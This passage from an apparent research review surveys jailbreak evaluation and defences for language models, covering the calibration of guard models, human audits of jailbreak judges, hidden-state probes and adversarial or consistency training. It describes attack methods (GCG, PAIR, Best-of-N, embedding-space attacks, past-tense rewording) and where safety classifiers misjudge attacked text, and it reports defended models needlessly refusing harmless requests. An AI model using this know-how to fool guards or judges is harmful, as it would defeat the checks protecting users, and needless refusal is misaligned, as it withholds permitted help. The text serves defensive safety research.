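| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 30.3 | 59.6 | 23.2 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 8.8 | 46.2 | 24.0 | 20.8 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 22.7 | 50.5 | 40.4 | 26.1 | 21.5 |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 59.4 | 54.4 | 19.4 | 12.1 |
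| WildGuard | 14.4 | 6.3 | 34.9 | 18.8 | 13.1 |

The average ECE for prompts rose from 21.1% on the ordinary sets to 50.8% under attack. (The paper reports 54.0%, which leaves out WildGuard.) For answers, the average over all nine guards hardly changed, from 21.3% to 20.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because jailbreaks change the prompt more than the answer. The stable average is reassuring for attack success rates, which depend on labels for answers, although an ECE of 20% is still poor.

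Part of the rise for prompts comes from the mix of examples. The plain HarmBench set contains only harmful requests, and the jailbreak set presumably does too. On a set like that, every "safe" label is wrong, even if the guard's confidence would be reasonable on ordinary traffic. With the plain HarmBench requests as the baseline, the average rises only from 37.2% to 50.8%, and both Aegis guards do slightly better under attack. This comparison is also imperfect, because the plain set includes requests for copyrighted text, which some guards may not treat as unsafe.

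A high ECE can also come from underconfidence, where labels are right more often than the guard's confidence implies. WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that the guard catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and at this score at most 13.4% of all its labels were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong labels, so at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points in WildGuard's ECE must come from underconfidence, unless the paper computed the two scores on different labels. The original Llama Guard is a clearer case of overconfidence. Its ECE was 69.3%, and underconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above 50% because the confidence in the likelier of two labels is at least 50%.

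The direct evidence of overconfidence comes from ordinary prompts. On one such set, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their labels a confidence above 90%, far more than their accuracy justified. The two Aegis guards and MD-Judge did not clearly show this pattern.

### Answers from different models

Liu and colleagues also split the answers to jailbreak prompts by the model that wrote them. Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 to 49.4% on answers from Solar, and WildGuard's ranged from 9.2% on Qwen to 37.3% on Koala. The researchers note that some guards were trained on answers from a single source. Llama Guard was trained on answers from Llama models, which may be why it had its lowest ECE on Llama 2. But Llama Guard 3 had a higher ECE on Llama 2's answers (27.4%) than on Qwen's (17.1%).

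Some of this variation is probably chance, since each group had only 33 to 69 answers spread over up to 15 bins. If a bin contains four answers, each with a confidence of 0.9, the share that are correct can't be exactly 90%, so the gap is at least 0.1 even for a perfectly calibrated guard. MD-Judge's ECE averaged 21.2% over the ten groups but was 12.9% on the full set, as one would expect if small groups inflate the measure. The full-set ECE could also be lower because opposite errors on different models cancel out.

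A guard model can also label an answer based largely on the prompt. Liu and colleagues replaced the answers to 200 prompts with a blank space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave the label "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. A jailbreak study that uses such a guard as its judge may count a useless answer as a successful jailbreak because the request was harmful.

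Temperature scaling, which divides both label scores by a constant, lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) for answers under attack only from 20.3% to 17.1%. It can't correct an attack success rate, because it doesn't change which label scores higher.

Newer guards aren't reliably better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average expected calibration error of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 13.8% for the 8B version of Qwen3Guard on seven datasets, five of which Liu and colleagues also used. Its own guard averages 8.8%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) finds that guard models' safety scores change when an answer is paraphrased, especially in smaller models.

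### Familiar harm in an unfamiliar format

Changes of format provide perhaps the clearest sign that distance from training harms calibration. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested the 0.6B version of Qwen3Guard, which was trained to label prompts and answers. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 2% and 9% on eight tests of that kind, but between 39% and 49% on records of AI agents using tools (ATBench) and cases that it had to judge against a written policy (PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench). All six public guards they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one of these three benchmarks.

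To fix this, they turned 1,000 safety cases into up to five formats each, including conversations and agent records, and trained the guard on all of them. Part of the training compares the guard's confidence on a case with the average probability it gives to the correct label when the same case appears in other formats. For example, if the confidence is 0.95 and that average is 0.60, training pushes the confidence down. Training penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Each table cell shows the F1 score on the left and the ECE on the right, both in percent.

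| Benchmark | Original guard | Full training | Training without the confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 9.8 / 49.2 | 66.4 / 7.9 | 66.0 / 26.4 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 4.3 / 41.4 | 64.8 / 10.0 | 66.8 / 38.1 |
| DynaBench | 56.7 / 39.5 | 74.9 / 5.9 | 74.8 / 25.4 |

Training on more formats made the guard's labels much better even without the confidence penalty, but its confidence remained unreliable. With the penalty, the guard still made many mistakes, but its confidence was somewhat useful for predicting them. Scores on ordinary prompts and answers barely changed.

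The new benchmarks contain different cases from the old ones and may be harder, so format may not explain the whole rise in the original guard's ECE. Pham and colleagues train their guard on partly synthetic data and don't claim that it copes with new kinds of harm. They also give no separate results for answers to jailbreak prompts, the case that matters most for studies of confident harm.

### Human labels for answers that a judge had flagged

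*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compares four judges (Aegis Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) with human labels. It identifies three shifts that can move a judge's inputs away from its training data. An attack may distort the answer, a new model may write in a different style, and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, may be harder to recognise than others.

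They took 100 requests from HarmBench and attacked Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B in five ways (one passage says four):

- Direct prompting sends the plain request and samples several answers.
- GCG searches for a string of text that makes a compliant opening likely.
- GCG-REINFORCE also uses a judge's scores to guide the search.
- PAIR has a second model rewrite the request repeatedly.
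- Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters and tries up to 10,000 times per request.

People rated the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted 3 or higher as harmful. The raters judged compliance, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. The team labelled 2,370 answers and paid outside workers to label another 4,272. The team checked 90 of the workers' assignments and found 95% agreement on whether the answer was harmful.

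The paper counts 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, which add up to 6,642, but another passage gives the total as 6,442. The paper also lists the harmful answers as 78% of the total and the harmless ones as 22%. These percentages are probably swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of 6,642 and the paper reports that the number of answers fell as the harm rating rose.

StrongREJECT had already scored all these answers, and people saw only those it flagged as harmful. If the counts are right, people found only about 22% of the flagged answers harmful. This suggests that false alarms can outnumber real successes, though the figure isn't StrongREJECT's precision in a typical study, because the team chose the mix of attacks and models.

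For the main comparison, the team selected 2,746 answers so that half were harmful for each pair of attack and model, which means random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four judges averaged 57% accuracy according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama's answers and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Answers from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

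When JailJudge scored Llama's answers, a harmful answer scored higher than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. At 50%, no cutoff would reliably separate the two groups, so a badly chosen cutoff doesn't explain the judge's errors.

Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. Three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of answers overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the answers that all the other judges got wrong. On some requests, almost all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict. Accuracy rose to 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, but the team chose these requests using the same labels it used to measure accuracy, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

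### What a coin flip on flagged answers means

The audit leaves out easy cases such as obvious refusals, so it does not show that judges are right only half the time in ordinary use. Suppose an attack produces 900 obvious refusals and 100 answers that StrongREJECT flags. A second judge that recognises all the refusals and guesses on the rest is right 95% of the time, but the audit would report an accuracy of 50%.

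Another study, *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026), fits this explanation. One person rechecked 10% of the answers from twelve models, not only flagged ones, and agreed fairly well with the judge. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.71 to 0.91. Pal used a different judge and different attacks, so selection may not be the only reason the two studies' results differ.

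Agreement was lower for models that gave more harmful answers under attack (a correlation of −0.96), and the judge's confidence was a poor predictor of agreement. Its average confidence on each model's answers correlated with κ at only 0.31, which isn't statistically significant. With twelve models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.75, so a strong relationship is still possible. The test also compares only averages for whole models, so it can't show whether the judge was less confident about the particular answers it got wrong.

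Attack success rates count the answers that a judge flags as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects these rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. If an attack has a reported success rate of 90% and the judge's precision is 30%, the corrected rate is 27%. In the paper's highlighted example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The paper shows the corrected rates only in charts.

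The correction depends on how many flagged answers each request has. If each flagged answer has a 30% chance of being truly harmful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is harmful is 30% with one flagged answer and 83% with five. The team therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers instead of stopping at the first. But if a judge keeps making the same mistake on one request, five flagged answers may be little better evidence of harm than one.

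Multiplying by precision can also only lower a success rate. It ignores harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, and nobody labelled those. Pal gives a standard correction that allows for both kinds of error:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it flags. If the reported rate is 40%, the true rate is about 29% when s is 0.9 and f is 0.2, but about 64% when s is 0.6 and f is 0.05.

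### Reading harm from a model's hidden states

If judges struggle with unusual text, another option is to use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states (the vectors it computes while processing a prompt). Liu, He and colleagues report in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* that probes separate harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model has written anything. Their detector, which combines probes from several layers, stayed above 94% accuracy under attack. They conclude that the signal persists even when the model complies, which would mean that a model can process a request as harmful and still answer it.

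Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, also found that probes were over 98% accurate when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. But the probes detected only 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts in two collections not used in training, although they correctly labelled 79% to 95% of new harmless prompts.

The probes seem to have learned how harmful prompts are worded. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached accuracies between 84% and 100% on the original datasets, without access to any hidden states. When Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts to make the content harmless but kept the sentence structure, the probes still labelled 63% to 92% of them harmful. After a rewrite that also changed the sentence structure, the probes recognised at least 83% as harmless. Individual words also misled the probes, which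 raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

Despite these results, hidden states may still contain a general signal of harm. Each probe learned from one harmful and one harmless dataset, which may differ in style as well as content, and a more varied training set might have produced a better probe. Wang and colleagues believe that the models understand harm, because three models labelled at least 96.5% of prompts correctly when asked directly. But that test used four standard datasets rather than the rewritten prompts, so the models may have relied on some of the same superficial patterns.

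The 99% figure is therefore compatible with the failures on new data. High accuracy means little unless the harmful test prompts come from new sources and the harmless ones look like them. The same caution applies to the earlier finding that internal activity separates harmful from harmless answers more clearly as an answer gets longer. Even a good probe needs a cutoff, which developers usually set so that it flags only a small share of harmless prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that this share can be very different in real traffic.

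### Which findings depend on the judge

False alarms can inflate the success rate of an embedding-space attack because the attack gets many chances and needs only one flagged answer, as in the tests that drew 10,000 answers per request. False alarms can also outnumber correct flags when harmful answers are rare. If 0.1% of answers are harmful and the judge flags 1% of the harmless ones, about nine in ten flagged answers are false alarms.

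Judge errors can make estimates of harmful probability mass too high or too low. In a small tree of continuations, mislabelling one branch that has probability 0.3 changes the estimate by 0.3. The measured entropy gap between refusals and harmful answers may also be too large if the judge labelled incoherent answers as harmful.

Comparisons are safer if the judge makes errors at the same rate on both sides. The difference between two true rates is then

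true difference = reported difference / (s − f)

For any judge that does better than chance, s − f is between 0 and 1, so the reported difference has the right sign and is, if anything, too small. Errors of this kind would not explain away the large effect of recovery training on answers with harmful openings. But the audit found that accuracy varies with the attack and the model, so the assumption is least reliable when studies rank different attacks or models by small margins.

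Other findings don't depend on a judge. The perplexity of a given text and the divergence between a safety-trained model and its base model at each position are calculated from the models' own probabilities. The experiments with random strings and Harry Potter questions had known correct outputs. These results can show that a model is confident in certain words, and in some cases that the words are right. A study that claims a model is confident in a harmful answer also has to establish that the answer is harmful.

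A judge's average accuracy isn't enough here, because its mistakes may be concentrated among fluent answers that only sound compliant. Pal recommends that people check at least 10% of the answers, sampled across models and levels of judge confidence. For claims about confident harm, the sample should also cover different levels of token confidence and include answers the judge did not flag.

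## Training on embedding-space attacks as a test of the coverage explanation

If models give harmful answers because their safety training left gaps, filling some of them should reduce harmful answers, even on inputs the new training didn't contain. Since 2024, several teams have tested this by training models on requests with slightly altered embeddings and then attacking the models with ordinary text. The altered embeddings don't match any text, so the training can't have included the text attacks used in the tests.

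### An inner search and an outer update

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, alternate between attacking a model and training it to withstand the attack. Their attack is a limited form of embedding-space attack. It adds no free vectors, but shifts the embedding of each token in a harmful request x by a vector δᵢ no longer than ε. With the weights fixed, ten steps of gradient descent look for the shifts that make a harmful answer h most probable:

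δ* = the δ that maximises log p(h | x + δ), with every ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The outer update then fixes δ* and adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log p(r | x + δ*) + log p(h | x + δ*) − log p(a | u)

Here r is a refusal and a is a good answer to an ordinary request u. The first term rewards refusal despite the attack, the second penalises the harmful answer, and the third keeps the model useful. The full version weights each term.

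Suppose the search raises the probability of the harmful answer to 0.5 and lowers that of the refusal to 0.2. The first two terms then sum to 0.92. If the update changes these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.8, the sum falls to −2.77. The sum can keep falling because log p(h) has no minimum. In early experiments this term tended to dominate, and models in which it fell too far stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost switch it off once it falls below a threshold. They also tested a variant without ordinary requests, which instead sets a target for how far the probabilities should move from those of the original model.

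The limit ε is small, between 5% and 7.5% of the average length of a token's embedding for three of the five models. (For the other two, the main text gives 10% and the appendix up to 30%.) Two perpendicular embeddings of equal length are 1.41 times that length apart, or 28 times a limit of 5%. A search with this limit could not turn one such token into the other, and it can never add a word or change the word order. The training therefore covers a small region around each request in the data, and a text attack that adds or replaces words will usually fall outside it.

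### Protection against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests. Each cell in the table shows the percentage before training on the left and after training on the right. The suffix attack adds an optimised string to each request, and the rewriting attack uses a second model to reword the request.

| Model | Suffix attack success | Rewriting attack success | Harmless requests answered |
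|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25 / 5 | 40 / 40 | 97.5 / 65 |
| Gemma 2B | 70 / 5 | 27.5 / 15 | 100 / 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 / 17.5 | 90 / 77.5 | 100 / 100 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75 / 5 | 87.5 / 10 | 100 / 99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 97.5 / 95 |

The protection extended to text. A control experiment suggests that it came from the altered embeddings and not from additional refusal training. When the team trained Gemma and Phi with the variant but left out the attacks, the success rate of the suffix attack changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, or one request. With the attacks included, it fell by 52.5 points for Gemma and 25 for Phi.

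After training, the rewriting attack still worked as well as before on Phi and nearly as well on Mistral. This fits the coverage explanation, because a request with a string added keeps its original wording, while a rewritten one may share little with the training data. But Zephyr resisted both attacks after training, so the kind of attack isn't the only factor.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between models' resistance to embedding attacks and to suffix attacks. A correlation of this size would give the reported p-value of 0.0075 with only four models, so it is weak evidence of a general relationship.

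Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, repeated the training on six models and tested six attacks. The success rate fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and attack and rose in the other, from 5.6% to 8.0%.

They also offer a mathematical reason why training on embeddings might protect against attacks on the input itself. They study a simplified, linear transformer that learns a regression task from N examples in its prompt. An attacker may shift the last M examples by up to ρ each. Up to constants C and C′, the model's expected error is then at most

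C × (1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C′

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. With two singular values of 1, the fraction is 2 when ε is 0, 1 when ε is 1, and 0.12 when ε is 2. So training with larger shifts in the embedding space lowers the limit on the error from attacks on the original inputs.

This is only an upper limit, and C′ remains however large ε is. The singular values are those of the trained matrix, so they may depend on ε. If doubling ε also doubled every singular value, the fraction would stay the same. The attacker in the simplified model shifts numbers slightly, whereas a text attack adds or replaces whole words. The theorem makes transfer to text less surprising, but it doesn't explain why the transfer happened in real models.

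### The cost in refusals and quality

As with encoded requests, the results for harmless requests show whether a model has simply learned to refuse more. After training, Phi answered 65% of them, down from 97.5%, while Gemma still answered all of them. These were easy requests, such as one for a story about a brave knight. The original models refused none of the 5,700 multiple-choice questions they were given in chat format. After training, Zephyr refused 217, Phi and Mistral 20 each, and Gemma five.

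An older method, R2D2, trains on text suffixes instead of embeddings and needs about 300 times as much computation. The Zephyr model trained this way answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it complied with harmful requests that began with "Could you please". Xhonneux and colleagues saw similar behaviour when chatting with their own models. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands, so the models had apparently learned to treat the grammar of a command as a sign of harm.

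Continuous training nevertheless helped with politely worded harmful requests, whose success rate fell from 52.5% to 0% for Zephyr and from 42.5% to 15% for Mistral. So the models had learned to refuse more than just commands, although the team found that the judge missed some harmful answers.

The losses were larger in Fu and Wang's tests. They had a language model compare each model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows the percentages before and after training. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that a model won, adjusted for the length of the answers.

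| Model | Suffix attack success | Rewriting attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 | 64.4 / 7.8 | 76.9 / 36.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 | 56.0 / 12.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 | 86.7 / 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 | 86.0 / 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 | 46.2 / 15.2 | 91.1 / 77.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 | 64.0 / 41.8 |

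Mistral's resistance to the rewriting attack improved far more here than in the 2024 test, but its win rate fell sharply. Some of the apparent safety may exist only because the model no longer answers anything well. The low win rate could reflect needless refusals or poor answers, and Fu and Wang don't separate the two.

They also propose a version of the training that evens out the singular values, in line with their theory. It raised Vicuna's win rate to 65.1% but lowered Llama 3.1's to 29.7%. They also reduced the weight of the safety term from 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself preserve more of a model's usefulness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evening out the singular values.

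### Defences inside the network

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) moves the attack from the embeddings to the hidden layers. If f is the part of the network before the attacked layer and g the part after it, the attack adds a perturbation δ that changes g(f(x)) to g(f(x) + δ). The researchers typically perturb four layers spread through the network, and only at prompt positions. Hidden layers represent text more abstractly, so they expected that a perturbation there might correspond to many different wordings.

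For Llama 3 8B, they compared refusal training with and without attacks on embeddings and hidden layers. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With both kinds of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Harmful opening | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Suffix | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples plus suffix | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

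Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement against three of the attacks. This differs from the control in the earlier study, where training without perturbations hardly helped. The perturbations mattered most against rewriting, which succeeded more often after plain refusal training than before. The experiment doesn't show how much of this benefit came from perturbing the hidden layers, because no version of this model was trained with only the embeddings perturbed.

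The training made the model only slightly less useful. The trained model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so they may have missed refusals worded in other ways. They also estimate from reading answers that sometimes most of the attacks their judge marked as successful had failed, so the true attack success rates were probably lower.

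*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a way to train a model, without searching for attacks, so that harmful text disrupts its internal representations. When the researchers gave Llama 3 8B the opening of a harmful answer, the trained model's representations began to differ sharply from the original model's while it was still processing that opening, from the tenth layer onwards. A separate detector could use this change to stop the answer. Circuit breakers are meant to interrupt a harmful answer whatever prompt produced it, whereas continuous adversarial training teaches the model to refuse under attack.

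### The retest of circuit breakers

The developers of circuit breakers reported that embedding-space attacks succeeded on only 15.7% of requests to a protected Mistral model and 9.6% of requests to a protected Llama 3 model. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) suspected that the attack had been too weak, because in other fields attacks that can change the input without limit nearly always succeed.

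Schwinn and Geisler raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7% by changing how the search updates the vectors and what text it starts from. When they also generated 20 answers per request and counted any harmful one as a success, both rates rose to 100%. The judge's mistakes don't seem to explain this. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 answers that it had labelled harmful and found that one was harmless, but several other answers to the same request were harmful. Of 20 answers labelled harmless, three were harmful.

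The same attack also succeeded on every request to the ordinary versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. Xhonneux and colleagues found that unlimited attacks broke all their models, including those trained to resist. The retest refutes the original claim about unlimited embedding attacks, but it doesn't show that circuit breakers fail against text attacks. Schwinn and Geisler recommend unlimited embedding attacks as a sanity check, because a low success rate suggests that something is wrong with the attack.

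An unlimited attack isn't a fair test of the coverage explanation either, because no training set can cover every possible vector. Experiments with random strings also show that freely chosen vectors can force a model to write text it never learned.

### Stronger text attacks in 2026

Text attacks have also become stronger. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* reports a June 2026 evaluation of Llama 3 8B with each of the three defences. An older suffix attack succeeded on more than half of the requests against the undefended model, but on at most a tenth against any defended version. A new attack, which learns from a judge's scores, succeeded on 45% to 72% of requests against the defended versions, compared with 73% to 80% against the undefended model.

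Each attack could draw up to 512 answers per request, so these rates apply to a persistent attacker. They are also too high, because judges overstated success rates by as much as 213% compared with human labels, reporting about three times the corrected rate. One person did the labelling, which covered circuit breakers but neither form of adversarial training, so the true success rates against those two defences are uncertain.

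Attackers trained on one robust model often worked on other robust models too. This suggests that different defences leave some of the same gaps.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that rewriting a request in the past tense or translating it can still defeat adversarially trained models. They attribute these failures to coverage, arguing that the training protects the model around each request in the data but includes too few kinds of request. They use a second language model to generate more varied prompts, apply continuous adversarial training to those, and report substantially better protection than earlier methods. That result favours the coverage explanation, although more varied prompts may also help a model learn what makes a request harmful.

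### Teaching the same refusal across rewordings

Consistency training broadens coverage with text instead of vectors. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of a model. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, sees a plain harmful request x that it already refuses. The student sees a reworded version x̃ designed to get around refusals, and writes an answer y. Training then reduces the average difference between their log-probabilities for each token the student wrote:

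dₜ = log p_student(yₜ | x̃, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the student gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.001, d is 6.4 and the training pushes strongly against that word. If both give the fortieth word a probability of 0.9, d is zero. The teacher predicts each word from the answer so far, so if its own safety training mainly affects the first words, the student may learn little from it about the rest.

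Han and colleagues applied consistency training to three models with 4 to 20 billion weights, using 100 harmful requests, and tested them on 100 others. Reworded requests succeeded 32% to 38% of the time before training and at most 1% of the time after. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. These attackers succeeded on about 97% of requests to the original models, but on at most about 1% of requests to the models with consistency training.

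Fine-tuning the student on refusals the teacher had written in advance protected it less well. The attacker then succeeded on 12% of requests to one model and 4% to another, averaging about 5% across all three models. (The abstract implies 13%, and the introduction gives 87%, which is probably the defence rate, given by mistake.) This fine-tuning also reduced gpt-oss-20b's scores on three tests of general ability to single digits and made it refuse harmless requests much more often. Consistency training preserved more of its ability, but the paper gives no rate of needless refusals for the models trained against jailbreaks.

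The results show that refusals can extend to new requests and rewordings, but the team didn't test codes, rare languages or altered embeddings. The near-zero success rates also depend on the attacker. Reinforcement learning needs some early successes to learn from, and a well-defended model may provide almost none. An attacker first trained on a weaker model might do better.

### What success and failure can show

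The strongest support for the coverage explanation comes from Gemma 2B in the 2024 study. Training on altered embeddings protected the model from suffixes it had never seen, while the same training without the attacks did not. The attack-trained model still answered all 40 harmless requests. A general tendency to refuse can't easily explain these results together, but it may partly explain those for Phi, which refused many more harmless requests after training.

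But this evidence supports a weaker claim than the usual one. The successful attacks were outside the small regions that the training covered, so the model must have generalised from the examples in those regions. Coverage matters, but so does what the model learns from the examples, such as whether it learns to recognise harm or a style of command.

Failures are even harder to interpret. If a trained model still complies with a past-tense request, the training may not have covered that wording, or refusal may not generalise even with good coverage. The inner search may also have been too weak and found only perturbations that were easy to resist, so the training covered less than the researchers intended. One experiment gives little sign of this. Training Gemma with a single search step reduced the success rate of suffix attacks by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps.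 However, the difference is only four requests out of 40, and both searches may have missed much more effective perturbations.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by attacking the trained model with a longer search under the same limit ε. If the longer search succeeded, the training didn't cover the region properly. If it failed but ordinary rewordings still worked, the training covered the region but didn't protect the model outside it.

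### Confidence before and after training

None of these studies compares the perplexity or entropy of harmful answers before and after training. Xhonneux and colleagues come closest by plotting the cross-entropy loss on the harmful target during an attack. When the attack had to stay within ε, the trained models resisted better than the originals. Without a limit, the loss approached zero for every model, so even the trained models gave the target a probability close to 1. But the attacker chose the target, so the loss doesn't measure how confident a model is in a harmful answer it generates itself.

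Comparing average entropy before and after training could be misleading. Xhonneux and colleagues used the same refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that", for every harmful request, which could widen the entropy gap even if the harmful answers stayed the same.

A better test would give the original and trained models the same harmful answers and compare the probability each model assigns to each word after the opening. If training lowered only the opening's probability, it would have made harmful answers rarer without making the model less confident once it had begun one. Circuit breakers might give a different result, because they are meant to disrupt the model while it processes harmful text. Anyone with the models' weights could make this comparison for all three defences.
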